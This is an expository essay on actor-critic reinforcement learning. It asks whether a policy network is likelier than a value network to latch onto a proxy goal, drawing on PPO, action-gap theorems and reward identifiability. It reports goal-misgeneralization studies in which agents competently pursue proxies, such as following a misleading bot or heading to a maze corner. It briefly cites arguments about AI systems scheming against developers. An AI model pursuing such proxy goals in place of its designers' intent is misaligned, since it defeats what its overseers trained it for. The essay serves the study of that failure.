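# Action ranking and return prediction: does training constrain an actor less than its critic?

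## What are the actor and the critic each trained to get right?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many of its most widely used methods are actor-critic methods. An actor-critic agent contains two learned functions, usually neural networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts future reward. Both learn from the same experience, but training scores them by different criteria. The actor's criterion seems more forgiving, which suggests the conjecture that the actor is more likely than the critic to end up relying on a simple proxy for the goal the agent's designers intended.

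### States, returns and values

At each step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a reward *r*, which is a single number. A state is a complete description of the world, but the agent often gets only a partial observation of it, such as the pixels on a game screen. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, notes that the literature tends to write *s* for both states and observations, and the formulas below do the same.

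The return is the sum of future rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose an agent stands three moves from a coin worth 10, nothing else gives a reward, and γ is 0.9. If it walks straight to the coin, its return is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. The actor is the policy. For a short list of possible actions, the network usually computes a score *h* for each one and turns the scores into probabilities:

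$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{h(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{h(s,b)}}$$

Adding 1,000 to the actor's score for every action in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no meaning in units of reward.

Three further quantities describe how well things are going. The value *V* of a state is the expected return from there if the agent follows its policy. *Q* is the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and only then follows its policy. The advantage *A* is the gap between them:

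$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$
$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$
$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In the coin example, suppose moving right leads toward the coin, moving left drops the agent into a pit and ends the game with nothing, and the current policy moves right 80% of the time here and makes no mistakes afterwards. Then *Q* is 8.1 for right and 0 for left, and *V* is 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48. The advantage is +1.62 for moving right and −6.48 for moving left. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. They indicate which action is better than the agent's usual behavior in this state, but not whether the state's expected return is high or low.

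### One update of PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the actor-critic method that matters most in what follows. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the same objective, with the same kind of learned critic, as the standard it departs from. PPO's critic learns *V*, which takes only the state as input, so the critic by itself cannot show which action is best.

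At the start of an update, the program runs several copies of the current actor for a fixed number of steps and records the states, actions and rewards.

Next it uses the critic to estimate an advantage for every action taken. The building block is the one-step surprise, the amount by which a step turned out better than the critic's forecast:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The usual recipe, generalized advantage estimation, adds up this surprise and the later ones, with a weight that shrinks by a factor γλ per step:

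$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When λ = 1 and the game has finished, the intermediate forecasts cancel and the sum is the observed return minus *V*(*s*). If the critic forecast 6.0 at the coin spot, and the agent moved right and collected 8.1, the estimated advantage is +2.1.

Now the actor changes. Write ρ for the new probability of the recorded action divided by its old probability. PPO adjusts the actor's weights to maximize

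$$L^{\text{actor}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The loss is the negative of this objective. Raising an action's probability increases the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. The clip stops the gain once the probability has moved by a fraction ε, often 0.2, so in the running example, raising the probability of moving right from 0.8 increases the objective only until it reaches 0.96 in that update. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the full penalty in place. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no constraint on the update.

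Finally the critic changes, to reduce the squared gap between its forecast and a target:

$$L^{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2\right]$$

The critic's target is the return that followed, commonly with the critic's own estimate standing in for rewards after the last recorded step. In the example, the loss is (6.0 − 8.1)² = 4.41. Returns vary between visits to the same state, and their mean is the single prediction with the smallest average squared error, so this loss moves the critic's estimate toward *V*(*s*). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) uses separate parameters for the actor and critic losses. In other designs, the actor and critic share layers and are trained on a weighted sum of the two losses.

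The critic's loss penalizes any error in magnitude. A critic whose predictions are all 3 too high has a squared error of 9 at every step, even if it ranks every state correctly. The actor's objective penalizes probability placed on actions that did worse than the critic's forecast and rewards probability placed on actions that did better. The overall level of the return cancels when the forecast is subtracted. If every return from the coin spot rises by 100, the critic has to learn the new level. Once it has, the advantage is 108.1 − 106.0, which is still 2.1, so the actor's update is the same as before.

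The size of an advantage does affect the size of the update, which matters when updates for many states change the same network weights. The actor also depends partly on the critic, which helps compute the advantages the actor learns from. With λ = 1 and complete games, the critic's forecast *V*(*s*) is only a baseline that the program subtracts. Before clipping, errors in that baseline make the updates noisier but don't change their average direction. With λ below 1, errors in the critic's forecasts for later states also enter the actor's training signal.

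### Underspecification

The idea that a looser training criterion leaves more room for the wrong solution draws on work outside reinforcement learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied ordinary prediction, in which a training pipeline picks a function *f* from a class F to make its average error on the training distribution small. They call the pipeline underspecified if it could return many different functions with about equally small error. The functions in this near-best set, F*, make nearly the same predictions on data like the training data but may differ on other data. Selecting only by error on the training distribution therefore doesn't favor the function the designers would want.

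Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at rate β and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, when nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.8 and *D* = 2 grows at 0.3 per day, as does one with β = 0.35 and *D* = 20. But the model predicts that about 8% of the population is ill at the peak of the first epidemic and about 58% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early infections and got parameter pairs that matched the data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which pair they got depended on the starting value of *D* in the fitting procedure.

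Neural networks behave similarly. The same group trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. On standard test images, their accuracies clustered at 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the misleading feature does help on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information that the image alone might lack, so the most accurate predictor on that data had to use it. When a problem is underspecified, F* contains a sound predictor that is as accurate as any other member, but training may return a different one.

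Later work extends the idea. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and found that they were similarly accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats the seed-to-seed spread as an extra source of variance and calculates how much more evidence that variance requires for a claim that one model beats another. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest stress test that can decide between two models that fit the data equally well.

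### Proxies and goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) made the link for reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that in some of their training environments, the relation between state and reward is itself underspecified, meaning that more than one feature of the scene predicts the reward perfectly. The designers intended one of these features. Any other is a proxy, a feature or goal that agrees with the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere.

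Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on the correct reward acts competently in a new situation but pursues a proxy for the intended goal. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, it could earn this reward by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It skilfully avoided obstacles while its reward fell below zero, although it could observe the negative rewards. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of capability generalization, because no goal, intended or otherwise, describes what the agent was doing. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues count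 a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new setting.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal precisely. In its example, a mouse should find cheese in a maze, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and "go to the corner" is the proxy. A maze fails to distinguish the two goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose 1% of training mazes distinguish them, and training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best possible average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's first theorem shows that some policy meets this standard and still pursues the corner perfectly after deployment. The theorem holds whenever the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than the tolerance, which is 0.02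 here.

This definition compares goals by the behavior they make optimal, so it suits actors. If two reward functions agreed on the best route through every training maze, the definition would count those mazes as non-distinguishing, even if the returns along that route were quite different. To be indistinguishable from the intended goal when training a critic, a proxy must also match those returns, because the critic's loss depends on the error in its predicted returns.

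### The argument in four premises

With those pieces in place, the argument goes like this:

1. A policy is optimal if it puts the best action first in every state it visits.
2. A critic is accurate only if its numbers are right, that is, if its output in each state equals the expected return.
3. So more functions, resting on more kinds of feature, satisfy the condition on the actor than satisfy the condition on the critic.
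4. So the actor is likelier than the critic to end up on a cheap proxy.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of *Q* if "puts first" means that the policy always takes the best action. A policy that picks the best action only 51% of the time ranks it first but may still collect a poor return. Premise 2 describes the minimum of the squared-error loss, but the critic's target is the value of the current policy, so it changes whenever the actor does. Premise 3 is a mathematical claim that can be checked by hand on small examples. The word "more" needs care because an actor outputs probabilities and a critic outputs a single number, so the two sets of functions are in different spaces.

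The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) contains a mild version of this idea. It says that a policy may be easier to learn than a value function, because a policy maps states directly to actions, whereas a value function must account for rewards far in the future. It also says that on other problems the policy is harder to learn. "Easier to learn" is a different claim from "compatible with more proxies", though the two are easy to confuse.

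The argument needs more support for premise 4. The first three premises concern which functions would fit the training data, whereas premise 4 concerns which of those functions training finds. Suppose 90 of every 100 functions that fit the actor's training data rely on a proxy, compared with 10 of every 100 for the critic. If training picked from each set at random, the actor would be far more likely to misgeneralize. But if training reliably found one of the actor's functions that don't rely on a proxy, these proportions wouldn't matter.

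Researchers in this literature don't assume that training is equally likely to find every solution that fits the data. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to find some solutions before others, and to random effects such as the initial weights. Langosco and colleagues also say that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on inductive biases, and they expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or offer more frequent reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of their model, so their theorem shows that a misgeneralizing policy can pass but not how often one will. The training data also matter. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), language models trained on less diverse data learned solutions that were perfect on the training distribution but failed outside it, while more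 diverse data led to solutions that worked both on and outside it.

In each of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent behaved consistently across several random seeds. These include the CoinRun game, the most relevant case here, in which the actor and critic learned different proxies. This consistency is some evidence that training strongly favors a particular proxy rather than arriving at one at random. The fifty classifiers, by contrast, varied on pixelated images, which suggests an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

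The argument can still hold despite this, but it needs revision. If training favors whichever function is easiest to learn, then the argument depends on whether the easiest function that satisfies the actor's loss relies on a proxy that the critic's loss would have ruled out, and the number of functions that fit hardly matters. Premise 3 would then have to establish that some of the actor's extra solutions are easy to learn, which is a stronger claim than that the actor has more solutions.

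## Why does ranking actions leave more solutions open than predicting returns?

According to Premise 3, more functions satisfy the condition on the actor than the condition on the critic, because a correct ranking only has to satisfy inequalities, while a correct prediction has to satisfy equations.

### Inequalities and equations

Write *a*\* for the best action in state *s*. An actor with scores *h*(*s*,*a*) puts the best action first if

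$$h(s,a^*) > h(s,a) \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

A critic with output $\hat{V}(s)$ is correct only if

$$\hat{V}(s) = V(s)$$

An inequality that holds by some margin still holds after a small change to *h*, whereas any change to $\hat{V}(s)$ makes an equation false.

The difference is easiest to see in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of features, *h*(*s*,*a*) = *w*·φ(*s*,*a*). The actor's condition becomes

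$$w \cdot \left(\varphi(s,a^*) - \varphi(s,a)\right) > 0$$

Each such inequality holds for exactly the weight vectors on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, which form a half-space. With finitely many training states, the solutions are the overlap of finitely many half-spaces, which is an open cone. "Open" means that any small enough change to a solution gives another solution, and "cone" means that any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution. The cone is empty if the features can't express the ranking.

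A linear critic must instead satisfy one equation, *w*·φ(*s*) = *V*(*s*), for each training state. With *d* weights and *n* independent equations, the solutions form a flat set of dimension *d* − *n*. This set is a single point when *n* = *d*, and there is usually no solution when there are more states than weights.

A set of solutions with zero volume can still have many dimensions. For example, a linear critic with a million weights and five training states has a 999,995-dimensional set of exact solutions. The derivation therefore shows that a small random change to the weights leaves a correct ranking intact but almost certainly spoils an exact prediction, not that correct critics are scarce.

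An actor that ranks the best action first can still earn a poor return, because it may often pick other actions. Scaling up its weights makes it pick the top-ranked action more often without changing the ranking. With two actions, increasing the better one's logit lead from 0.04 to 5 raises its probability from 51% to 99.3%. Training can therefore keep raising the return by moving the weights outward along the cone of solutions that rank the best action first.

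In *Ranking Policy Gradient*, Lin and Zhou (2019) built a training method on the idea that only the order of the actions matters. Their agent learns "relative action values", scores that rank the actions but don't estimate returns. They also showed that REINFORCE, an early method for training an actor directly from observed rewards, amounts to learning to rank when it uses the usual exponential formula for probabilities, which suggests that an ordinary actor already learns a ranking.

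### The corridor

Suppose an agent stands in one of five cells in a row and can move left or right. A coin in cell 6 pays 10 on arrival and ends the game. Moving left from cell 1 leaves the agent where it is, and γ is 0.9. If the agent plays optimally after its first move, the values are:

| Cell | *V* = *Q*(right) | *Q*(left) | Action gap | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.561 | 5.9049 | 0.6561 | 0.328 |
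| 2 | 7.29 | 5.9049 | 1.3851 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 6.561 | 1.539 | 0.770 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.950 |

The action gap is the difference in *Q* between the best action and the second-best. In cell 3, for example, moving left takes the agent one step to cell 2, so *Q*(left) is 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561 and the gap is 8.1 − 6.561 = 1.539.

The gap is positive in every cell, so the constant rule "go right" is optimal. A network could implement this rule with all its input weights at zero. The critic has to output five different numbers, given by 10 × 0.9^(*d*−1), where *d* is the number of moves to the coin, so it needs the distance or something that determines it. A critic that ignores the observation does best by outputting the average, 8.19, which has a mean squared error of 1.48.

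There are 32 ways to assign a move to each of the five training cells, and only one is optimal, so training constrains the actor's behavior on those cells as tightly as it constrains the critic's output. The actor has more freedom than the critic in how it produces its output, because it can use almost any feature of the scene, or none.

In 1995, Dayan and Singh made a similar argument about a maze with a fixed penalty per move and no discounting. The advantages of the actions would typically be −1, 0 or 1, they wrote, while the values range up to the maximum distance to the goal, so they expected a neural network to represent the advantages more easily. Discounting weakens this contrast. In cells 2 to 5 of the corridor, the gap is always 19% of the value, so an actor that had to output exact advantages would also have to represent the distance. Ranking the actions requires only the sign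 of the advantage, which is the same in every cell.

### Errors that don't change the ranking

Any set of scores can be treated as an estimate of *Q*, though it may be a very poor one. Two kinds of error in such an estimate leave the best action ranked first.

One change that preserves the ranking of actions is to add the same offset *b*(*s*) to every action's score in a state. The offset can be any size and can differ between states.

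The other is any error smaller than half the action gap. If no estimate is off by more than *e*, the best action's score drops by at most *e* and the second-best action's score rises by at most *e*, so their order stays the same whenever 2*e* is less than the gap. This allows errors of up to 0.328 in cell 1 and up to 0.95 in cell 5.

In 2011 Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the second observation into a theorem. The aim was to explain why agents often behave almost optimally while their estimated values are still far off. In the theorem's setting, there are two actions and the agent takes the one with the higher estimate. The assumption is that close calls are rare. Writing *g*(*s*) for the gap in the optimal *Q*, it requires that for every *t* > 0

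$$P\left(0 < g(s) \le t\right) \le c\,t^{\zeta}$$

Here *c* and ζ are constants, and the probability is over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run.

The proof is short. Let ε be the largest error in the estimate of *Q* anywhere. The agent can pick the wrong action only where the gap is at most 2ε, and a wrong pick there costs at most 2ε. By the assumption, such states make up at most *c*(2ε)^ζ of the total. Multiplying the cost by the frequency gives *c*(2ε)^(1+ζ). The agent can make mistakes at every later step as well, and its mistakes may take it to close-call states more often than the optimal policy would go there. A further constant *C* covers both effects:

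$$\text{Loss} \le 2^{1+\zeta}\, c\, C\, \varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$$

The loss is the average shortfall in return compared with the optimal policy. The exponent ζ measures how rare small gaps are. At ζ = 0 (with *c* = 1), the assumption rules nothing out, and the loss bound shrinks only in proportion to the error, as in older results. At ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter, and at ζ = 2 to an eighth. The corridor is even more favorable because no gap is below 0.6561, so errors under 0.328 cause no loss.

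Critics usually minimize average squared error rather than the worst error. For root-mean-square error, Farahmand proved a weaker version with exponent 2(1+ζ)/(2+ζ), which is 4/3 when ζ = 1.

The effect appeared in a simulated walk along a chain of 500 states, with γ = 0.95. After *k* rounds of value iteration, which repeatedly refines an estimate of *Q*, the error shrank roughly like 0.95^*k* and the loss roughly like 0.95^(1.85*k*). By round 50, the factor is about 0.077 for the error and 0.009 for the loss.

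Near-optimal behavior can coexist with poor value estimates for two reasons. Errors in the estimates don't change the chosen action when the gap between action values is wide, and a wrong choice lowers the return only slightly when the gap is narrow. The actor therefore doesn't even need to rank all actions with similar values correctly to earn a nearly optimal return.

The theorem covers only familiar states. *C* compares the states that other policies reach with those that the optimal policy visits. If some policy can reach states that the optimal policy never visits, *C* becomes infinite and the bound rules nothing out, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do after somebody moves the coin.

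### Later refinements

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) extended the action gap to the *Q* of any policy and used it in training. The method trains the policy as a classifier and weights each mistake by the gap in that state. This resembles PPO, in which the size of the advantage scales the update. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) introduced rules for updating *Q* that widen the gap while keeping the optimal action optimal. Agents that acted on these values performed significantly better, even though widening the gap moves the values away from the true expected returns.

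Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result from two actions to any finite number. For agents that learn from a fixed set of *n* recorded steps, they proved that if the error in *Q* shrinks at a certain rate, the loss shrinks at that rate raised to the power 1 + α, where α plays the role of ζ. They argued that α = 1 is typical when states are continuous, and proved it for a *Q* that is linear in the state's features, under a mild condition on how the states are spread out. An error of order 1/√*n* then gives a loss of order 1/*n*. In their simulation, with 64 to 512 recorded steps, the loss fell roughly as *n* to the power −0.96. With finitely many states, the loss can shrink exponentially.

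None of this works directly for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. If *Q* varies continuously with the angle, there are always angles arbitrarily close to the best one that are almost as good, so the gap is zero. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, replaced the gap with three quantities. The exponent *p* describes how quickly *Q* falls away from its peak, *m* describes how common states with a weak peak are (higher is worse), and *q* describes how smoothly the error varies from one action to the next. If the error in *Q* shrinks like *n*^(−1/2), the best guaranteed rate for the loss, up to a logarithmic factor, is *n*^(−κ), with

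$$\kappa = \min\left\{\frac{p}{2(p-q)},\ \frac{m+1}{2m}\right\}$$

When *q* is 0, κ is 1/2 and there is no speed-up. With a rounded peak (*p* = 2) and a smooth error (*q* = 1), κ reaches 1, provided weak peaks are rare enough. The harmless offset is the special case where the error is identical for all actions and cancels completely. An error that is nearly identical for neighboring actions mostly cancels.

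All these results concern agents that choose actions by comparing estimates of *Q*. PPO's critic estimates *V*, which can rank actions only with the help of a model that predicts where each action leads. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyzes agents that rank actions with *V* and such a model, and finds the same threshold, that an error of Λ in an action's score can change the choice only where the gap is at most 2Λ. It also proves that the exponent in the one-step version of the bound can't be improved. An adverse arrangement of gaps removes the benefit. In one three-step problem, with rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, a persistent error of 0.1 in the scores can keep the loss at about 0.18 forever, even if every other part of learning is perfect.

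### When a better prediction gives a worse ranking

An agent that could look one step ahead would choose correctly if its critic's values were exactly right, but values that are only nearly right can lead it to the wrong choice. In *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, Weaver and Baxter (1999) gave the example of two states worth 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 are each off by 5 and keep the states in the right order, while estimates of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3 and reverse it.

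Weaver and Baxter also built a case in which standard training moves an agent from the right ranking to the wrong one. The agent can aim for state A or state B and reaches its target 80% of the time. It earns a reward only by staying in B. The true values are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B, so it should always aim for B. Its value function has a single weight *w* and estimates 2*w* for A and *w* for B. Any negative *w* ranks B first, so the cone of correct rankings is half of the number line. But the squared error is smallest at *w* = 0.88, which gives estimates of 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B, in the wrong order. The agent started at *w* = −10 and behaved optimally, but training moved *w* to 0.88.

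They found the same effect in backgammon. They took a partly trained network and trained a copy of it to predict the outcomes of the original's play. During one stretch, the copy's estimated prediction error fell by half while its results against a fixed opponent kept getting worse. Over the whole run, its share of wins dropped from 0.46 to as low as 0.30. In ordinary self-play training, about half the runs had a similar dip but recovered and ended up winning about 80% of games.

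The problem in these examples is that the function is too simple to fit the values. Anderson (2000), in *Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function*, showed this with a task of 13 states in a row. The best action switches once, between states 4 and 5, and three states further along carry heavy penalties. A network with one hidden unit can represent the switch, but not together with the sharp changes in value around the penalties. When this network learned *Q*, its total reward alternated between about −28, which is nearly optimal, and periods near −100. As it fitted the penalties better, it switched actions in the wrong place. A network of the same size trained directly as a policy settled close to −28. Learning *Q* also worked once the network had a second hidden unit.

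Anderson argued that a value function has to represent both the boundaries between regions with different best actions and the variation in value within each region, which doesn't affect the choice of action. But Anderson warned against drawing general conclusions from the example.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a good policy can be much easier to compute than its expected return. In one of their tasks, the state contains a logic circuit, each action evaluates one gate, and the agent earns a reward if the circuit's final output is 1. A good policy only has to evaluate each gate after its inputs, which a shallow network of reasonable size can do. To predict the return, the critic has to compute the circuit's output before any gate has been evaluated. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no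 network of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this for every circuit. Feng and Zhong also built tasks in which the best policy is as hard to compute as its expected return.

In experiments on four simulated robots, networks of every size tested approximated a good policy with less relative error than its *Q*. This evidence is weaker because the actions were continuous, so the networks had to match exact numbers for the policy as well as for *Q*, and inequalities can't explain the policy's lower error. The policy was also the output of a trained network, which may have made it easy for another network to copy.

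### From more solutions to more proxies

These results support premise 3, at least for tasks like the corridor. But the argument also requires that the actor's additional solutions include additional proxies, and that step has several problems.

No critic reaches zero error in practice, and once the criterion is "close enough", regression also leaves a region of solutions. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, studied the set of models whose training loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. For a linear model with squared error, this set is typically a solid ellipsoid, and they derived a formula for its volume. In the corridor, no straight line passes through all five values, but the line 5.61 + 0.859 × cell number misses none of them by more than 0.1. Whether the critic can do without the distance altogether depends on the tolerance and on γ.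 At γ = 0.9, a constant critic has a mean squared error of 1.48. At γ = 0.999, the five values all lie between 9.96 and 10, and the error of a constant critic falls to about 0.0002. The critic could then ignore the distance at almost no cost, and the asymmetry would nearly disappear. (The action gaps shrink as well, to 0.02 or less, so a *Q* estimate that is within 0.2% of the truth could still rank the actions wrongly.)

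Comparing the sizes of these regions also means little without a measure, a rule for how much weight each function gets. Semenova and colleagues use a prior distribution over functions as the measure when they define volume. In the corridor, the choice of measure can change the result. If the cells are numbered 1 to 5, the actor's score for right exceeds its score for left by *u*₀ + *u*₁*x* in cell *x*, and the direction of (*u*₀, *u*₁) is uniformly random, then the chance that right wins in all five cells is about 41%. If the cells are numbered −2 to 2 instead, the chance is about 15%, even though the available functions and the correct ones are the same.

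This is an old problem with treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates it with the puzzle of drawing a random chord across a circle, where the odds depend on how the chord is drawn and no method is more correct than the others. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes the same kind of reasoning in predictions that AI systems will scheme against their developers, and compares those predictions with a similar argument about overfitting. Far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit the data and generalize, so a simple count would predict that neural networks hardly ever generalize, but they often do.

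Training changes weights, but counting weight settings instead of functions still doesn't give a definite measure, because the 41% and the 15% are both counts of weight settings. A real training run has a definite measure, set by its random starting weights and its update rule, but using that measure raises premise 4 again, along with the question of which solutions training favors.

Much of the actor's extra freedom also has no effect on its behavior. The offset *b*(*s*) could depend on the coin, the wall or the color of the sky, but it cancels when the actor compares its scores, so two actors that differ only in their offsets behave identically in every state, including new ones. Behavior could differ only through the lead of one action's score over another's, which has to be positive in the training states but could change sign elsewhere.

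Suppose the corridor has an end wall in cell 7, directly behind the coin. At least three simple leads for "right" work in every training cell: a constant, the signed distance from the agent to the coin, and the signed distance from the agent to the wall. A critic can't use the constant, but it can use either the distance to the coin or the distance to the wall minus one. These two numbers are always equal in training, so both critics have zero error there.

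If the coin is now in cell 2 and the agent is in cell 3, with the wall where it was, the actor that uses the constant and the actor that uses the wall both go right, while the actor that uses the coin goes left. The critic that uses the coin outputs 10, and the critic that uses the wall outputs 8.1. In this example, the critic's equations ruled out the constant, one of the actor's two proxies, but not the wall, because the wall matches both the returns and the best actions.

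The critic's loss does rule out proxies that indicate the coin's direction but not its distance. If the coin were on the left in half of the training corridors, "go right" would fail, but a painted arrow pointing toward the coin would be enough for the actor. The arrow would be useless to a critic that needs the distance. The actor can also ignore how much the coin is worth, as long as it is worth something. The asymmetry therefore concerns magnitudes, and when two objects are always side by side in training, it gives no reason to expect the actor and critic to track different ones.

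## How much of the reward does a correct policy or value function pin down?

Collecting the coin and reaching the wall behind it are two possible goals, each based on a different feature. We can treat each goal as a reward function, which fits a perfect actor or critic if training on it would have produced exactly the same actor or critic. If fewer reward functions fit the critic than the actor, the critic rules out more proxy goals.

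Most of the answer comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward from behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves which changes to a reward leave each of the main functions that depend on it the same. The reward *R*(*s*,*a*,*s*′) can depend on the state, the action and the next state. The theorems concern which rewards fit a function, so they don't imply that a trained network contains anything that resembles a reward.

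### From Q to the best action

Neither network in a PPO agent learns *Q*, but *V* and *A* both follow from it once the policy is known. *Q* fixes the average reward for every action:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s')] = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

In cell 3 of the corridor, moving left has a *Q* of 6.561 and leads to cell 2, which has a value of 7.29. The reward for that move must therefore be 6.561 − 0.9 × 7.29 = 0.

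Skalse and colleagues call the remaining freedom S′-redistribution. It changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose one cell is slippery, so moving right succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place. A reward of 10 for succeeding and 0 for slipping averages 8, as does a reward of 5 for succeeding and 20 for slipping, so *Q* is the same for both. Rewards for impossible transitions can also take any value without changing *Q*. In the ordinary corridor, each move has only one outcome, so *Q* determines every reward the agent could receive.

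The advantage function *A* leaves a further kind of change free, potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(*s*), the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed potential-based shaping in 1999 as a way to give a learner extra rewards for progress without changing which policies are optimal, as *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) recounts. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the extra terms cancel along any path. Each state's potential is added to the return when the agent arrives and subtracted, at the same discount, when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions can't affect that. Shaping lowers both *V*(*s*) and *Q*(*s*,*a*) by Φ(*s*), so their difference, the advantage *A*, doesn't change.

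For example, if cells 1 to 5 have a potential of −10 and the exit in cell 6 has a potential of 0, every move inside the corridor now gives a reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and the reward for the last move rises from 10 to 20. In cell 3, *V* rises from 8.1 to 18.1 and *Q*(left) from 6.561 to 16.561, but the gap between them is still 1.539.

The potential at the exit needs to be zero. If it were −20 there and 0 elsewhere, the reward for the last move would be 10 − 18 = −8, and the agent would do better never to leave. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this condition for tasks that end. As long as it holds, the potential can be badly wrong, and can even change during training, without changing which policies are optimal.

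A policy that is merely optimal leaves much more free. Pick any new value function Ψ, and then any new reward *R*₂ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality for exactly the actions that were already optimal. The same actions are then optimal under *R*₂. Skalse and colleagues proved that these optimality-preserving transformations are the only changes with this property. A fine of 5 for every move left is a simple case. In cell 3 it lowers the advantage of moving left from −1.539 to −6.539, and moving right is still best.

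Their theorem assumes that the policy sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, because all actions tie. A critic that outputs 10 in cell 5 rules out that reward, which would make every value 0.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also considered the order of all policies from best to worst. Two rewards give the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. The optimal actions don't generally determine this order, except in the trivial case of one state with two actions.

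An actor's probabilities can carry more information than its ranking of actions. Under one common model of imperfect choice, the probability of each action is proportional to *e*^(β*A*), where *A* is the optimal advantage and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is known, the advantages can be recovered from these probabilities, so the policy determines the reward as precisely as *A* does. But PPO's objective doesn't require probabilities of this form. It keeps favoring a higher probability for the better action, so the final probabilities may reflect the length of training more than the difference in advantage between actions.

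### What V determines by itself

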